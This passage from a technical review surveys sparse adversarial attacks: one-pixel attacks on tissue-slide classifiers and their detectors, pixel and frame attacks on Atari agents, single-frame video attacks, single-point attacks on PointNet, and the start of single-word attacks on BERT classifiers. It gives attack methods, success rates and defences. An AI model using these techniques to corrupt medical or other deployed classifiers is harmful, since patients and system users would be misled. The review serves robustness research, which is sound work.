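Alatalo, Sipola and Kokkonen (2022), in *Detecting One-Pixel Attacks Using Variational Autoencoders*, tested an autoencoder-based detector on attacks against the same IBM classifier. An autoencoder is a network that compresses a picture and then tries to rebuild it. Theirs compressed each slide patch from 12,288 numbers to 500. They trained it only on unaltered patches, so it learned to rebuild ordinary tissue but not stray yellow pixels. A large difference between a patch and its reconstruction suggests tampering.

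How one measures the difference is crucial, since a single bad pixel can get lost among thousands of small errors. Alatalo and colleagues used the Minkowski distance:

D = (Σ |xᵢ − yᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

Here x is the patch, y is the reconstruction, and a larger p gives large errors more weight. Suppose every value in the reconstruction is off by 0.03, except the attacked pixel's three values, which are each off by 0.8. With p = 2, the ordinary Euclidean distance, the attack raises D by only 8%, from 3.33 to 3.60. With p = 7, the value the researchers chose, D rises about eightfold, from 0.12 to 0.94.

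The detector flagged 7,993 of 8,484 attacked patches, or 94%. Only 322 of the attacks had fooled the classifier, and the detector caught all of them. The 100% detection rate that Morshed and colleagues list applies only to these 322 attacks. With so few cases, the true miss rate for successful attacks of this kind could still be as high as about 1%.

This defence doesn't alter the pictures, so it doesn't reduce accuracy on those it lets through, but it does raise false alarms. Alatalo and colleagues show one example but give no overall rate. They chose the threshold to balance detection against false alarms on a separate set of patches. Even a low false-alarm rate could be a burden, because a system that checks 10,000 patches and wrongly flags 1% of them sets aside 100 for someone to inspect. Rare but genuine details may also be hard to rebuild, and those could be the ones a doctor most needs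 to see.

The researchers tested the detector on the earlier attacks with unrestricted colours, not on the colour-penalty version. They noted that the detector relies on colour errors. When they gave it a cat's face, it rebuilt the eyes, nose and mouth well but got the colours badly wrong. A brown pixel that blends into the tissue would produce a smaller error than a yellow one and might stay below the threshold. An attacker who knew of the detector could also make the search penalise reconstruction error, but the researchers didn't test this.

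### Repairing only the suspicious pixel

A median filter changes pixels all over the picture to remove one. Selective repair looks for the altered pixel, or a small patch around it, and rebuilds only that part. This should do less damage to real details if the program finds the right place.

Morshed and colleagues summarise three such methods:

- A denoising network that repairs selected patches had a success rate of 98.6% against one-pixel attacks on CIFAR-10.
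- A method that uses numerical optimisation to recover the picture reached 98.7%, in tests on CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits, but someone has to tune it by hand.
- A three-stage reconstruction based on difference maps reached 92%.

These rates come from three tests with different designs, so they don't show which method is best. None of the tests used tissue slides. It is also unclear how much the methods affect clean images. For the patch-selection method, the review lists altered image quality as a limitation but also reports that clean images stayed intact.

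*Recovery Guarantees for Compressible Signals with Adversarial Noise* (2019) describes a repair method that doesn't require finding the pixel first. A small number of fixed patterns can describe a natural picture fairly well, but not an isolated wrong pixel. The method therefore looks for a simple picture plus a few isolated errors that together explain the input. In a test on CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 125 by 125 pixels, it kept 275 of the 15,625 possible patterns for each colour channel, and the paper reports a substantial gain in accuracy under the one-pixel attack. But a picture rebuilt from under 2% of its patterns loses fine detail, which matters more when searching for small lesions than when telling cats from dogs.

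### A detector that judges batches of pictures

Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, compare a batch of incoming pictures with known clean ones, using the classifier's internal features, which are the numbers it computes just before its class scores. They measure how widely these features vary across the batch and how much random noise shifts each picture's features. To set the alarm threshold, the program repeatedly shuffles the clean and incoming pictures together and recalculates the difference. This limits false alarms to a chosen rate, here 5% of clean batches.

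The researchers also tested the detector on sparse attacks, but their main experiments used faint changes to whole CIFAR-10 pictures. In those experiments, the detector recognised every batch of ten attacked images. When the attacker knew about the detector and tried to evade it, the detection rate fell to 82% for batches of ten but was still 99.8% for batches of twenty.

Mixing in clean pictures weakened the detector more. In batches of 50, it raised the alarm 90% of the time when 40% of the pictures were attacked, but only 35% of the time when 20% were. It would probably miss a single altered patch among 50, which is 2% of the batch. The detector might be better at catching the attack's search, which sends thousands of nearly identical pictures to the classifier. Their features would vary far less than those of ordinary patches, although Zhou and colleagues did not test this. In a hospital,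 a new scanner or stain could also set off the alarm, because the test responds to harmless changes in the pictures.

### How realistic is the threat?

The attacker needs a way to test thousands of candidate pixels. With 200 candidates and an average of 44 generations, hiding mitosis in one patch took about 9,000 queries. The colour-penalty search could use more than 30,000, and on a server with four graphics processors it took about 73 seconds per patch. A hospital could limit or monitor queries, but this wouldn't help if it used a public model like IBM's, because the attacker could run the search on a private copy. With a secret model, the attacker would need either access to its scores or a picture altered to fool another model that also fools this one. Nobody has properly measured how well one-pixel attacks transfer between models in this way.

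The attacker must also change the image before the classifier reads it. In the Finnish studies, the program altered patches that were already cut from the slide and saved in a lossless format. A real system may cut the slide at different positions, resize it or compress it, any of which could move or blur the pixel. If the system's patches overlap, the same pixel would have to fool the classifier in several of them.

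Changing one patch also doesn't change the diagnosis of a whole slide, although Korpihalkola and colleagues suggest in their abstract that it can. Suppose a slide contains 20 clearly visible dividing cells in separate patches, and each attack has a 64% chance of success. Changing one pixel in each patch would hide about 13 of the 20. That could lower the estimate of how fast the tumour is growing, but the chance of hiding all 20 would be about one in 7,500. A pathologist who checks the slide could still see the cells, because the attack barely changes them. The danger is greater if the software decides which slides a person examines.

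Someone who can alter stored slides usually has simpler options, such as swapping two patients' files or editing the report. The one-pixel attack makes sense mainly if the attacker wants the slide to look genuine when someone opens it. Korpihalkola and colleagues emphasise data integrity for this reason. If the scanner digitally signs each file and the classifier checks the signature, the check can detect even a one-pixel change of any colour without removing real detail from the image. It fails only if the attacker can change the image before the scanner signs it or after the classifier checks it.

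## Atari agents and video: one pixel or one frame in a sequence

A program that plays a video game makes a series of decisions, and a mistake changes what it faces next. In *Minimalistic Attacks* (2019), Qu, Sun and colleagues found that a one-pixel change cut the scores of four trained agents by more than half in the Atari game Breakout. Altering about 1% of the frames was enough to make one agent lose almost all its points. Video classifiers also fail when a single frame changes, but a frame holds tens of thousands of pixels, so the attacker can alter far more than in a one-pixel attack.

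### How the agent reads the screen

The agents were trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts a neural network by trial and error to increase its reward, here the game's score. The trained network, called a policy, takes a picture of the game as input and gives each possible action a probability.

One frame doesn't show which way a ball is moving, so the policy receives the last four frames together. Each is greyscale and 84 by 84 pixels, so the input has 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers. When a new frame arrives, the oldest drops out. One of the four policies was trained with DQN (deep Q-network), a method that estimates how much future reward each action will bring. A softmax can turn those estimates into probabilities.

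In this black-box attack, the attacker sees only the frames and the action probabilities. Qu and colleagues searched for a harmful pixel with a genetic algorithm, a relative of differential evolution, using ten candidates and up to 400 queries. A greyscale frame has about 1.8 million one-pixel versions, so the search tries at most one in 4,500 of them, a far larger share than the CIFAR-10 search covered.

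### Is 0.01% of the input one pixel?

*Minimalistic Attacks* reports in its abstract that all four policies did significantly worse in Breakout after a change to 0.01% of the input. One pixel is 1/7,056 of a frame, or 0.014%, which rounds to that figure. But the policy receives four frames, which contain 28,224 values in total, and one value is only 0.0035% of that. The 0.01% figure fits the whole input only if the same pixel changes in all four frames, and the paper does not specify whether it does.

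Tekgul, Marchal and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, object that many attacks alter frames the agent has already stored. Outside a simulation, an attacker who controls only the screen or camera can change the newest frame but not the three before it. The altered pixel then stays in the input for three more decisions, each time in an older position in the stack, where it may have less effect or none.

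### The scores

Qu and colleagues tested the four policies on six Atari games. In Breakout, changing one pixel cut every policy's score by more than 50%. In another Breakout test, the DQN policy's score fell from 224 to 13.7 when the attack altered 6 of 535 frames, or 1.1%. In Qbert, changing two pixels cut the DQN policy's score from 10,000 to zero. The abstract lists the results for altering 0.01% of the input and 1% of the frames as separate findings, so they don't establish that changing one pixel in each of six frames is enough.

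Breakout gives the player five balls, so six altered frames is about one per ball. This suggests that nearly every well-timed error lost a ball. To test how much of the damage is due to the game rather than the network, one could force a random action at the same six moments and compare the scores. If the score fell just as far, the surprising result would be that so few pixels can change the action, since a few wrong actions would ruin the game whatever caused them.

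Breakout may also be an unusually easy target. Once the screen is shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, the ball covers only a pixel or two, so one changed pixel could hide it or look like a second ball, whereas one pixel can't imitate a cat or a dividing cell. A person shown the same small frame might be fooled too, and then the altered frame would not be an adversarial example in the usual sense.

### Choosing the moment

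*Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* set out the timing problem in 2017. In that paper's formulation, the attacker chooses a perturbation δₜ for each time step and a switch bₜ, which is 1 if the attack is on and 0 if it is off:

minimise the expected total reward, with each state sₜ replaced by sₜ + bₜδₜ and Σ bₜ ≤ Γ

Γ is the number of steps the attacker may alter. A one-pixel attack also requires each δₜ to change only one pixel. Solving this problem exactly is impractical because the number of possible schedules grows exponentially with the length of the game, and each altered frame affects the later ones. Attackers therefore use a simple rule to decide when to attack and a separate search to decide what to change.

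The rule in *Minimalistic Attacks* uses the entropy of the action probabilities, a measure of how uncertain the policy is:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Dividing the entropy H by the logarithm of the number of actions puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. With four actions, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.12, while 0.40, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.10 give 0.90. The attack targets frames with low entropy, on the assumption that a policy is most certain when the choice of action matters. For example, several moves may be equally good when the ball is far from the paddle, but only one may save the ball just before it arrives.

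This rule makes the pixel search harder because it selects the frames where the policy's preferred action has the largest lead over the alternatives. One-pixel attacks on image classifiers succeed most easily when the top class has a small lead. The attacker therefore has to trade off how easily a pixel can change the action against how much that change matters.

Certainty is also an imperfect sign of importance, and researchers have used other rules for choosing when to attack. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) compares several. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017) attacks when the agent expects a high future reward. In Breakout, this could happen while the ball is bouncing behind the wall and scoring, when moving the paddle makes no difference. *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement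 Learning* (2020) instead trains a model to predict the coming states and estimate the damage from each possible attack. For Atari, the model predicts the contents of the console's memory, because the picture doesn't directly give the ball's position.

In *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Li, Pan and Cambria point out that timing rules can contradict one another and that researchers set the thresholds by hand. They also criticise threshold rules for ignoring long-term effects. A result such as "1% of frames" therefore depends on the timing rule and the game as well as the policy.

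### How a rare error costs most of the score

In a hypothetical game with one ball, the ball reaches the paddle every 50 frames. Each return scores a point, and the first miss ends the game. Without an attack, the agent makes 200 returns, at which point the game ends. Only the frame just before each return is decisive, because the agent can recover from a wrong move on any of the other 49.

If each return fails with probability q, the expected score is the sum of (1 − q)ᵏ for k from 1 to 200.

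| Attack | Chance of missing each return | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 200 |
| Wrong action on a random 1% of frames | 1% | 86 |
| Pixel attack that works on 5% of decisive frames | 5% | 19 |
| Pixel attack that works on a third of decisive frames | 33% | 2 |

An attack that succeeds 5% of the time would barely affect an image classifier, but here it removes more than 90% of the score while altering at most one frame in 50. A fall in score is therefore not comparable with the success rates on CIFAR-10. The score may fall because the network is very fragile or because even rare errors greatly reduce the score in that game.

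Errors can also add up without ending the game. A wrong move leaves the paddle farther from where it should be, so the next correct move may come too late. It can also lead to positions that the agent rarely met in training, where it plays worse even on unaltered frames. The same number of altered frames should lower the score less in games where the player can recover from mistakes.

### Finding the pixel in time

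An attacker can't pause a camera feed to run the search, as they could with an emulator. At 60 frames a second, the attacker has 16.7 milliseconds per frame, so 400 queries would leave about 0.04 milliseconds for each. Tekgul and colleagues consider repeated querying unrealistic for this reason and because an attacker usually can't reset the environment and try again.

Their white-box alternative computes one perturbation in advance and adds it to every frame, which takes about 0.027 milliseconds. In three Atari games, this cut the agents' return by up to 100%, even when no pixel value changed by more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. As on small pictures, such a faint change has a Euclidean length close to that of a one-pixel change. Its length is at most 1.68, compared with 1 for turning a greyscale pixel from black to white in one frame and 2 for doing so in all four.

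Qu, Ong and Gupta kept the few-pixel limit and reduced the search time instead. Neighbouring frames look similar, so a pixel that works on one may help the search on the next. *Frame-Correlation Transfers Trigger Economical Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021) tests three ways of reusing earlier perturbations, again on four policies and six Atari games. Reusing them often cuts the computing time to nearly zero. The transfer here is between frames of one game, not between two policies. The paper also leaves open whether the attacker can reach the older frames in the agent's memory.

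### Newer agents

No one seems to have published a replication of the one-pixel attack on more recent agents. Newer tests mostly allow faint changes to the whole picture. *CIVA* (2026) attacks DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of how its surroundings change, known as a world model. The attack may shift every colour value in the agent's 64-by-64-pixel pictures by up to 24/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. The Euclidean length of that change can reach 10.4, six times that of turning one pixel from black to white.

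In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested four related agents on 20 simulated control tasks, attacking every frame, half the sequence or occasional frames. Early or frequent attacks did the most damage. These agents keep a running summary of everything they have seen, so one altered frame can affect their decisions long after a four-frame stack would have dropped it. Changing one pixel in an early frame might therefore affect them for longer than it would affect the Atari agents, although later clean frames could correct the summary. The benchmark did not test single-pixel attacks.

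Other work attacks robots and simulated bodies. The black-box attack in *SEBA* (2025) left an agent with a reward of 1.61 on a running task, compared with 150.72 under a standard white-box attack. The attack in *Attention-Guided Patch-Wise Sparse Adversarial Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) is sparser. It changes selected patches of the image by at most 4/255 per value, and in some groups of tasks it reduced the robot's success rate to almost zero. Neither result shows how these systems would respond to a one-pixel change, since even a patch contains many pixels.

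### Changing one frame of a video

A video classifier gives a whole clip one label, such as "arranging flowers". It takes no actions, so an error can't lead it into a worse situation. *Just One Moment* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2020) attacks these classifiers by changing one frame out of 32. Its white-box attack follows the gradient for 30 small steps and may change every pixel value in the chosen frame by up to a fixed limit.

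The experiment used 4,000 clips from Kinetics-400, ten for each of 400 actions, and the attack was defined for clips that the network had classified correctly. The table gives the share of clips whose label changed under different limits on how much pixel values could change, measured on the 0-to-255 scale.

| Network | Limit 2 | Limit 4 | Limit 8 | Limit 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 83% | 95% | 99% | 100% |
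| SlowFast | 73% | 90% | 96% | 98% |
| ir-CSN | 60% | 79% | 91% | 97% |

Altering one frame in a 32-frame clip is a far larger change than altering one pixel in a small picture. If color values run from 0 to 1, shifting every value in a 224 by 224 frame by only 2/255 adds up to a total change of about 1,180, while changing one pixel can add at most 3. A clip of 32 such frames has about 1.6 million pixels. Limiting the attack to one frame restricts when it can act but hardly restricts what it can do at that moment. The equivalent for a sound recording would be rewriting a whole stretch of it instead of one sample.

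The choice of frame still mattered because of how the networks are designed. I3D's first layer combines five frames at a time, but its weights on the fifth average 0.10 in size, compared with 0.01 to 0.03 for the others. The network also skips forward as it processes the clip, so every fourth frame has much more influence than the rest. SlowFast sends all 32 frames through one branch and every fourth frame through another, and the vulnerable frames were exactly the eight that both branches use. In ir-CSN, which treats frames evenly in its first layers, all frames were fairly vulnerable. No one has explained the position of harmful pixels in pictures as specifically.

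An attacker can find the weak frames without gradients, because random noise also did more harm on them. One hundred clips were enough to identify the weakest. Fifteen viewers compared original clips with altered ones. They often noticed the larger changes in a still frame, but when the clips were playing, they reported a difference less often than they did for two identical clips. This result is plausible because an altered frame lasts only 33 to 40 milliseconds, but the test used only four different videos.

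Hwang and colleagues also built perturbations that work on clips the attacker has never seen. Using 1,500 clips to build the perturbation and a perturbation limit of 32, they fooled each network on more than 80% of new clips by changing one frame. In a live stream, the attacker doesn't know where the classifier will start its clip. But the weak frames in I3D and SlowFast recur every four frames, so altering four suitably spaced frames in every 32 always hits one of them. With perturbations built from 1,000 clips, this fooled the networks more than 70% of the time.

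Other studies confirm that altering one frame can be enough, though the success rate depends on the network and the attack. *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos* (2018) reports a success rate of 59.7% with one altered frame; reaching 100% took eight. *Adversarial Attacks for Optical Flow-Based Action Recognition Classifiers* (2018) tested classifiers that use optical flow (the estimated motion between frames). Of the clips that one attack fooled, nearly 60% needed only one altered frame. The attack in *Sparse Adversarial Video Attacks with Spatial Transformations* (2021) added noise and also shifted parts of the image, and it fooled the I3D network on 99.5% to 100% of clips by altering one frame. None of these studies limited the attack to one pixel of that frame.

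## Point clouds: moving a single point

A point cloud describes an object as a set of points in space, such as those recorded by a laser scanner, each with three coordinates. In one experiment, moving a single point out of 1,024 fooled PointNet, a widely used classifier, on 98.7% of the objects tested, far above any one-pixel success rate on ordinary pictures. But a point can move any distance, while a pixel's colour has a fixed range, and the successful attacks usually left the point well away from the object, where a simple filter finds it.

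### How PointNet reads a shape

The points in a cloud have no order, so a classifier has to give the same answer however a file lists them. Qi, Su and colleagues (2016), in *PointNet*, achieved this in three steps:

1. A small network h, the same for every point, turns the point's coordinates into a list of features, 1,024 in the standard version.
2. For each feature, the classifier keeps only the largest value that any point has. This is maximum pooling.
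3. A second network γ turns these maxima into class scores.

As a formula, for a cloud S of points xᵢ:

f(S) = γ( maxᵢ h(xᵢ) )

Suppose a cloud has three points and the network computes two features:

| Point | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Maximum | 0.9 | 0.8 |

An attacker now moves C to a place where its features are 2.5 and 3.0. These become the new maxima, so A and B no longer affect the class scores, even though they haven't moved. If the network averaged the features instead, the same move in a cloud of 1,024 points would raise neither average by more than 0.003.

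### Critical points

In the original cloud, A and B are critical points, meaning that each supplies at least one maximum. C supplies none, so deleting it doesn't change the output. Qi and colleagues proved that the output stays the same as long as all critical points remain and no added point has a feature value above the existing maximum for that feature. They also proved that there are at most as many critical points as features. With 1,024 features and 1,024 points, this limit still allows every point to be critical, but in their pictures the critical points form a sparse skeleton of the object.

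Qi and colleagues took this as a reason for PointNet's robustness, and the network does withstand random damage. Deleting half the points lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 3.8 percentage points, and a network trained with outliers stayed above 80% accuracy when a fifth of the points were outliers. *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Point Sets* (2019) argues that attacks on the critical points still succeed. This is consistent with the theorem, which doesn't cover a point placed where its features exceed the maxima.

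An attacker who uses gradients can only work with critical points. Moving a non-critical point slightly changes none of the maxima, so its gradient is zero and gives no direction. A search without gradients can use any point, because it can try distant positions directly.

### Nudge attacks

*Nudge Attacks on Point-Cloud DNNs* (Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2020) tests both approaches. The white-box attack picks the points with the largest accumulated gradients and moves them in the direction that makes misclassification more likely. The black-box attack uses differential evolution with 100 candidates over 10 generations. This takes about 1,000 queries, compared with up to 40,000 for the attack by Su and colleagues. Both were tested on PointNet and on DGCNN, a network that combines each point with its nearest neighbours, using computer-designed objects from 10 classes (ModelNet10) and 40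 classes (ModelNet40). The table gives untargeted success rates.

| Dataset and network | One point, gradient | One point, search | Ten points, gradient | Ten points, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelNet10, PointNet | 12.3% | 20.8% | 37.7% | 38.6% |
| ModelNet10, DGCNN | 35.4% | 80.2% | 92.3% | 95.0% |
| ModelNet40, PointNet | 25.0% | 32.7% | 61.7% | 63.4% |
| ModelNet40, DGCNN | 36.5% | 66.3% | 90.0% | 87.1% |

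The paper's headline ranges, 12–80% for one point and 37–95% for ten, run from the lowest to the highest rates in this table. The rates count any change of label, including on objects the network already misclassified. The paper reports a sample of 256 clouds, but the four one-point search rates correspond to 21, 81, 33 and 67 successes out of 101. With 101 clouds, each rate could be off by eight or nine percentage points.

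The search beat the gradient attack in every one-point test. This may be partly because gradients are zero at non-critical points. Zhao and colleagues also tuned the gradient attack only for PointNet on ModelNet10, which could explain why it did so much worse on DGCNN.

Some of the successes are due to chance. The gradient attack changed PointNet's label on 25.0% of the ModelNet40 clouds, but moving a random point about as far in a random direction changed it on 12.0%. Targeted attacks with one point were harder and succeeded 4% to 41% of the time.

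Moving one point can also change the labels a network gives to other points. In room scans, DGCNN labels each of 4,096 points as wall, chair and so on, and moving one point cut its accuracy from 86.9% to 63.1%.

### The one-point attack and its companion

Tan and Kotthaus (2021), in *Explainability-Aware One Point Attack for Point Cloud Neural Networks*, put more effort into choosing the point. They used integrated gradients, a method for estimating how much each input number contributed to a prediction:

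IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

Here F is the class score, x is the input and x′ is a neutral baseline. The formula averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies that average by the difference between the two. The attack picks the point with the largest contribution and moves it step by step to lower the predicted class's score, adding random noise whenever progress stalls.

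Tan and Kotthaus attacked only ModelNet40 objects that the network had classified correctly. The last column shows the average distance from the moved point to the nearest original point. Each object fits in a cube two units wide.

| Network | One-point success | Distance from the original cloud |
|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 98.7% | 0.85 |
| PointNet++ | 99.1% | 16.1 |
| DGCNN | 90.9% | 1.69 |

A companion attack starts with one point and adds more until the label changes. It succeeded on 100% of objects for PointNet, 99.5% for PointNet++ and 100% for DGCNN. On PointNet, it moved an average of two points according to one of the paper's tables and six according to another. According to the abstract, moving one point has an "almost 100% success rate" on popular networks. The one-point attack came that close on PointNet and PointNet++, but on DGCNN only the companion attack did.

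The one-point success rate on PointNet is three to four times what Zhao and colleagues reached on the same dataset. Choosing the point by its raw gradient, which is also a poor guide to single pixels, lowered the rate from 98.7% to 82.5%. Leaving out the noise lowered it to 56.1%. A better attack could therefore probably achieve much higher rates than Zhao and colleagues did, although each team trained its own networks, which may differ.

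The attacker has little control over the new label. With one point, Tan and Kotthaus could make PointNet assign its second most likely class to 58.5% of objects, a randomly chosen class to 20.9% and the least likely class to 6.3%. Untargeted attacks made PointNet label many kinds of object "radio" and nearly every door "curtain".

Both teams also tested whether the attacks transfer to other models, and got conflicting results. Zhao and colleagues found that clouds with one point moved to fool PointNet also fooled DGCNN 33.5% of the time, and a second PointNet 19.9% of the time. Compared with the 12.0% from random moves, the effect on the second PointNet is modest. There is no such baseline for DGCNN, and any distant point might fool it. Tan and Kotthaus found that DGCNN and PointNet++ largely withstood clouds made for PointNet.

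### Fewer points or shorter moves

The attack on PointNet moves a point more than 40% of the cube's width, into empty space. The attack on PointNet++ moves it eight cube widths. Tan and Kotthaus consider the PointNet distance acceptable because it averages 0.49 along each axis, which they equate to 62 of the 256 grey levels in a picture. A person would still recognise the object, so the cloud counts as an adversarial example, but the stray point would be easy to see.

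Kim, Hua and colleagues (2020), in *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds*, looked for the smallest set of points that could change the label without distorting the object much. Their attack minimises

λ₁ × (number of points moved) + λ₂ × (distance from the original cloud) + max(0, margin)

The last term disappears once the label is wrong. Counting points makes the problem too hard to solve exactly, so the program gives each point a weight between 0 and 1 and minimises the sum of the weights. On PointNet, it succeeded on 89.4% of ModelNet40 objects by moving an average of 36 points. About half of these were critical points, and about 80% were critical or close to a critical point. One point is enough when distance hardly matters, so the higher number comes from keeping the points near the surface.

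Tan and Kotthaus compare their distance of 0.85 with 0.019 for this attack, but that probably exaggerates the gap, because the distances Kim and colleagues published seem to be squared. If they weren't, an older attack in their comparison would have fooled PointNet 86% of the time with points that ended up only 0.0002 from the original cloud on average. Without the squaring, 0.019 becomes about 0.14.

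*Less Is More* (Tang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) shows the trade-off more directly. Its white-box attack searches the 256 points with the largest gradients for a subset whose moves reinforce one another. The distances below assume that all the moved points travel equally far.

| Points moved | Success on PointNet, ModelNet40 | Distance moved per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.8% | 0.32 |
| 5 | 98.0% | 0.20 |
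| 10 | 98.7% | 0.14 |
| About 34 | 100% | 0.09 |

So two points were usually enough, and they moved much less than the point in the one-point attack. The paper gives no success rate for one point. Its explanation of the reinforcement is less convincing than its results. The method selects points where the loss curves upward, but upward curvature implies the opposite of the inequality the paper gives as its definition of cooperation. The experiments also don't compare the chosen subset with an equal number of points picked by gradient alone.

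Tang and colleagues also attacked two newer networks, Point Transformer and Mamba3D. They succeeded on every ModelNet40 object, moving an average of 52 points for Point Transformer and 49 for Mamba3D. They tested the smaller limits only on PointNet, so these results don't show whether moving one or two points would fool the newer networks.

Which network is easiest to fool depends on how far the attack can move points. Kim and colleagues penalised distance and found DGCNN the hardest of five networks to fool, with a success rate of 62.2% even after moving 107 points. Zhao and colleagues moved single points an average of 1.68 on PointNet, and found DGCNN easier to fool than PointNet. DGCNN's use of neighbouring points may reduce the effect of small shifts but let one distant point affect many others.

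Someone attacking a real scanner has a reason to use few points, since each false point needs its own laser or mirror, according to Zhao and colleagues. They cite work that could reliably add about 60. Tang and colleagues instead attached 3D-printed patches to objects and rescanned them, and PointNet misclassified the examples they show. Because a scanner doesn't sample the same points twice, a patch has to work as a small surface instead of a chosen point.

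### Filtering out the stray point

One common filter measures each point's average distance to its two nearest neighbours and deletes the point if this distance exceeds the cloud's average by more than 1.1 standard deviations. Suppose ordinary points have a neighbour distance of 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the attacker's point has one of 0.85. The limit, calculated with the attacker's point included, is about 0.09. This is far below 0.85, so the filter deletes the point. It also deletes some ordinary points, but removing half the points in a cloud has little effect on PointNet's accuracy.

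In Tan and Kotthaus's test, a simple outlier filter flagged 98.6% of the one-point attacks and identified the right point. They concede that their attacks therefore pose no serious threat to existing networks, although they give no false-alarm rate for the filter. *Extending Adversarial Attacks and Defenses to Deep 3D Point Cloud Classifiers* (Liu, 2019) likewise found point cloud classifiers easy to attack but easier to defend than image classifiers.

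Zhao and colleagues were less optimistic, but they tested a cruder filter that deletes the points farthest from the object's centre. It can miss a stray point between the legs of a chair and delete the ends of the legs instead. Attacks with 10 points still succeeded about 20% of the time, and attacks with 150 points about 70% of the time.

Attackers who know about a filter can get around it if they are allowed to move many points. *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks* (Sun, Koenig and colleagues, 2020) tested a defence that combines the neighbour filter with a network that fills in missing points. Accuracy was 84.5% under an attack that ignored the defence and 0% under one designed for it. *Adversarial Shape Perturbations on 3D Point Clouds* (Liu, Yu and Su, 2019) found that some attacks that deform the whole shape also survive point removal.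 Neither result shows that moving one point could get past the filter, because the filter would confine that point to a thin layer around the surface. None of these studies tested a one-point attack under that restriction.

### Replacing the maximum

To test whether maximum pooling causes the weakness, Tan and Kotthaus replaced it in PointNet's last pooling layer and repeated the one-point attack.

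| Pooling | Accuracy without attack | One-point success | Distance from the original cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 87.1% | 98.7% | 0.86 |
| Average | 83.8% | 44.8% | 2.96 |
| Sum | 76.7% | 16.7% | 2.53 |
| Median | 74.5% | 0.9% | 0.10 |

The median result is the easiest to explain. One point's features, however extreme, can move the median of 1,024 values only to a neighbouring value. An average has no such limit, so moving a point far enough can still shift it, much as one extreme neighbour can in graph networks that average over neighbours. This fits the longer distances in the table.

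With 1,024 points, the sum is always 1,024 times the average, and the next layer could cancel that factor. The gap between average and sum pooling (44.8% and 16.7%) must therefore come from how the networks trained or how well the attack suited them. Tan and Kotthaus had tuned the attack for maximum pooling and kept the same settings for the alternatives, so their results may understate how vulnerable the alternatives are. The accuracies for maximum and average pooling are also identical to those Qi and colleagues had published, and may come from that paper instead of the networks under attack.

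Median pooling isn't a general defence either. Sun and colleagues trained PointNets to resist attacks that shift every point by up to 0.05 per coordinate. Under such an attack, the network with median pooling was only 7.5% accurate, compared with 16.1% for maximum pooling and 25.1% for sum pooling. Pooling that limits the effect of one large change can therefore be the worst choice against many small ones. A learned method that sorts the values before combining them raised accuracy to 47.0%, but Sun and colleagues didn't test it against single-point attacks. *Robust Pooling through the Data Mode* (2021) also attributes errors on clouds with outliers to pooling, and proposes a more robust operation for PointNet and DGCNN.

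### Points and pixels compared

One point is 1/1,024 of these clouds, the same share as one pixel of a CIFAR-10 picture, so the share can't explain why moving a point works so much better. Tan and Kotthaus tested another explanation, the limit on a pixel's values, by running their attack on a ResNet-18 that classified handwritten digits. The attack fooled the network on 1.2% of 1,000 digits when the chosen pixel had to stay between black and white, and on 51.7% when it could take any value.

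The attack that reached 98.7% on PointNet is therefore closer to a pixel attack with no limit on the pixel's value than to the one-pixel attack of Su and colleagues. It shows that changing one point can be enough to fool a point-cloud classifier, but not that point clouds are more fragile than images under equal limits. A fairer comparison would keep the moved point inside the object's original bounds, or within the usual distance between neighbouring points.

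Max pooling probably explains much of the remaining gap between 51.7% and 98.7%. A standard ResNet-18 averages its features over the whole image before the final layer, and PointNet with average pooling failed at a similar rate, 44.8%. The similarity could be a coincidence, since the networks had different tasks and the digit classifier was far more accurate. Still, the results suggest that changing one element, with no limit on its value, can often fool a network that averages, and that max pooling makes the attack easier.

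## Text: replacing a single word

Replacing one word is often enough to fool a text classifier, but the success rate depends on which words the attacker may use. Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, changed the classifier's label for 68% to 94% of correctly classified sentences, depending on the dataset and classifier. When Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, allowed only a few close synonyms for each word, one swap fooled the classifier on 20% of movie reviews, compared with 94% for Xu and colleagues on the same collection. The choice of words matters because a replacement can change the sentence's meaning, in which case the new label may be correct.

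### How a word differs from a pixel

Both studies used BERT, a language model that researchers often adapt to classification. A text classifier first looks up each word's embedding, a list of numbers, in a table. Swapping a word replaces its whole embedding, but only with another one from the table. No word lies a tenth of the way from "good" to "bad", so the attacker can't make the change smaller, as they could with a colour. A changed word is also harder to miss than a single odd pixel, because the reader sees every word.

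A 20-word sentence and a 30,000-word vocabulary give about 600,000 single-word substitutions, compared with 17 billion one-pixel versions of a CIFAR-10 picture. A computer can try every substitution. Xu and colleagues did this for BERT, which took 12 minutes per news text and 7 minutes per movie review on one graphics processor. If such a search finds no word that changes the classifier's answer, there is none in the vocabulary, whereas the pixel searches could not rule out a successful one-pixel change.

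One word of a 20-word sentence is also a far larger share of the input than one pixel of a CIFAR-10 image. The same share of the image would be about 51 pixels.

### Two measures: κ and ρ

Xu and colleagues start with the sentences that the classifier labels correctly. For each sentence and each word in the vocabulary, they ask whether putting that word in place of another, at any position, changes the label. They call such a change a flip. This gives two measures:

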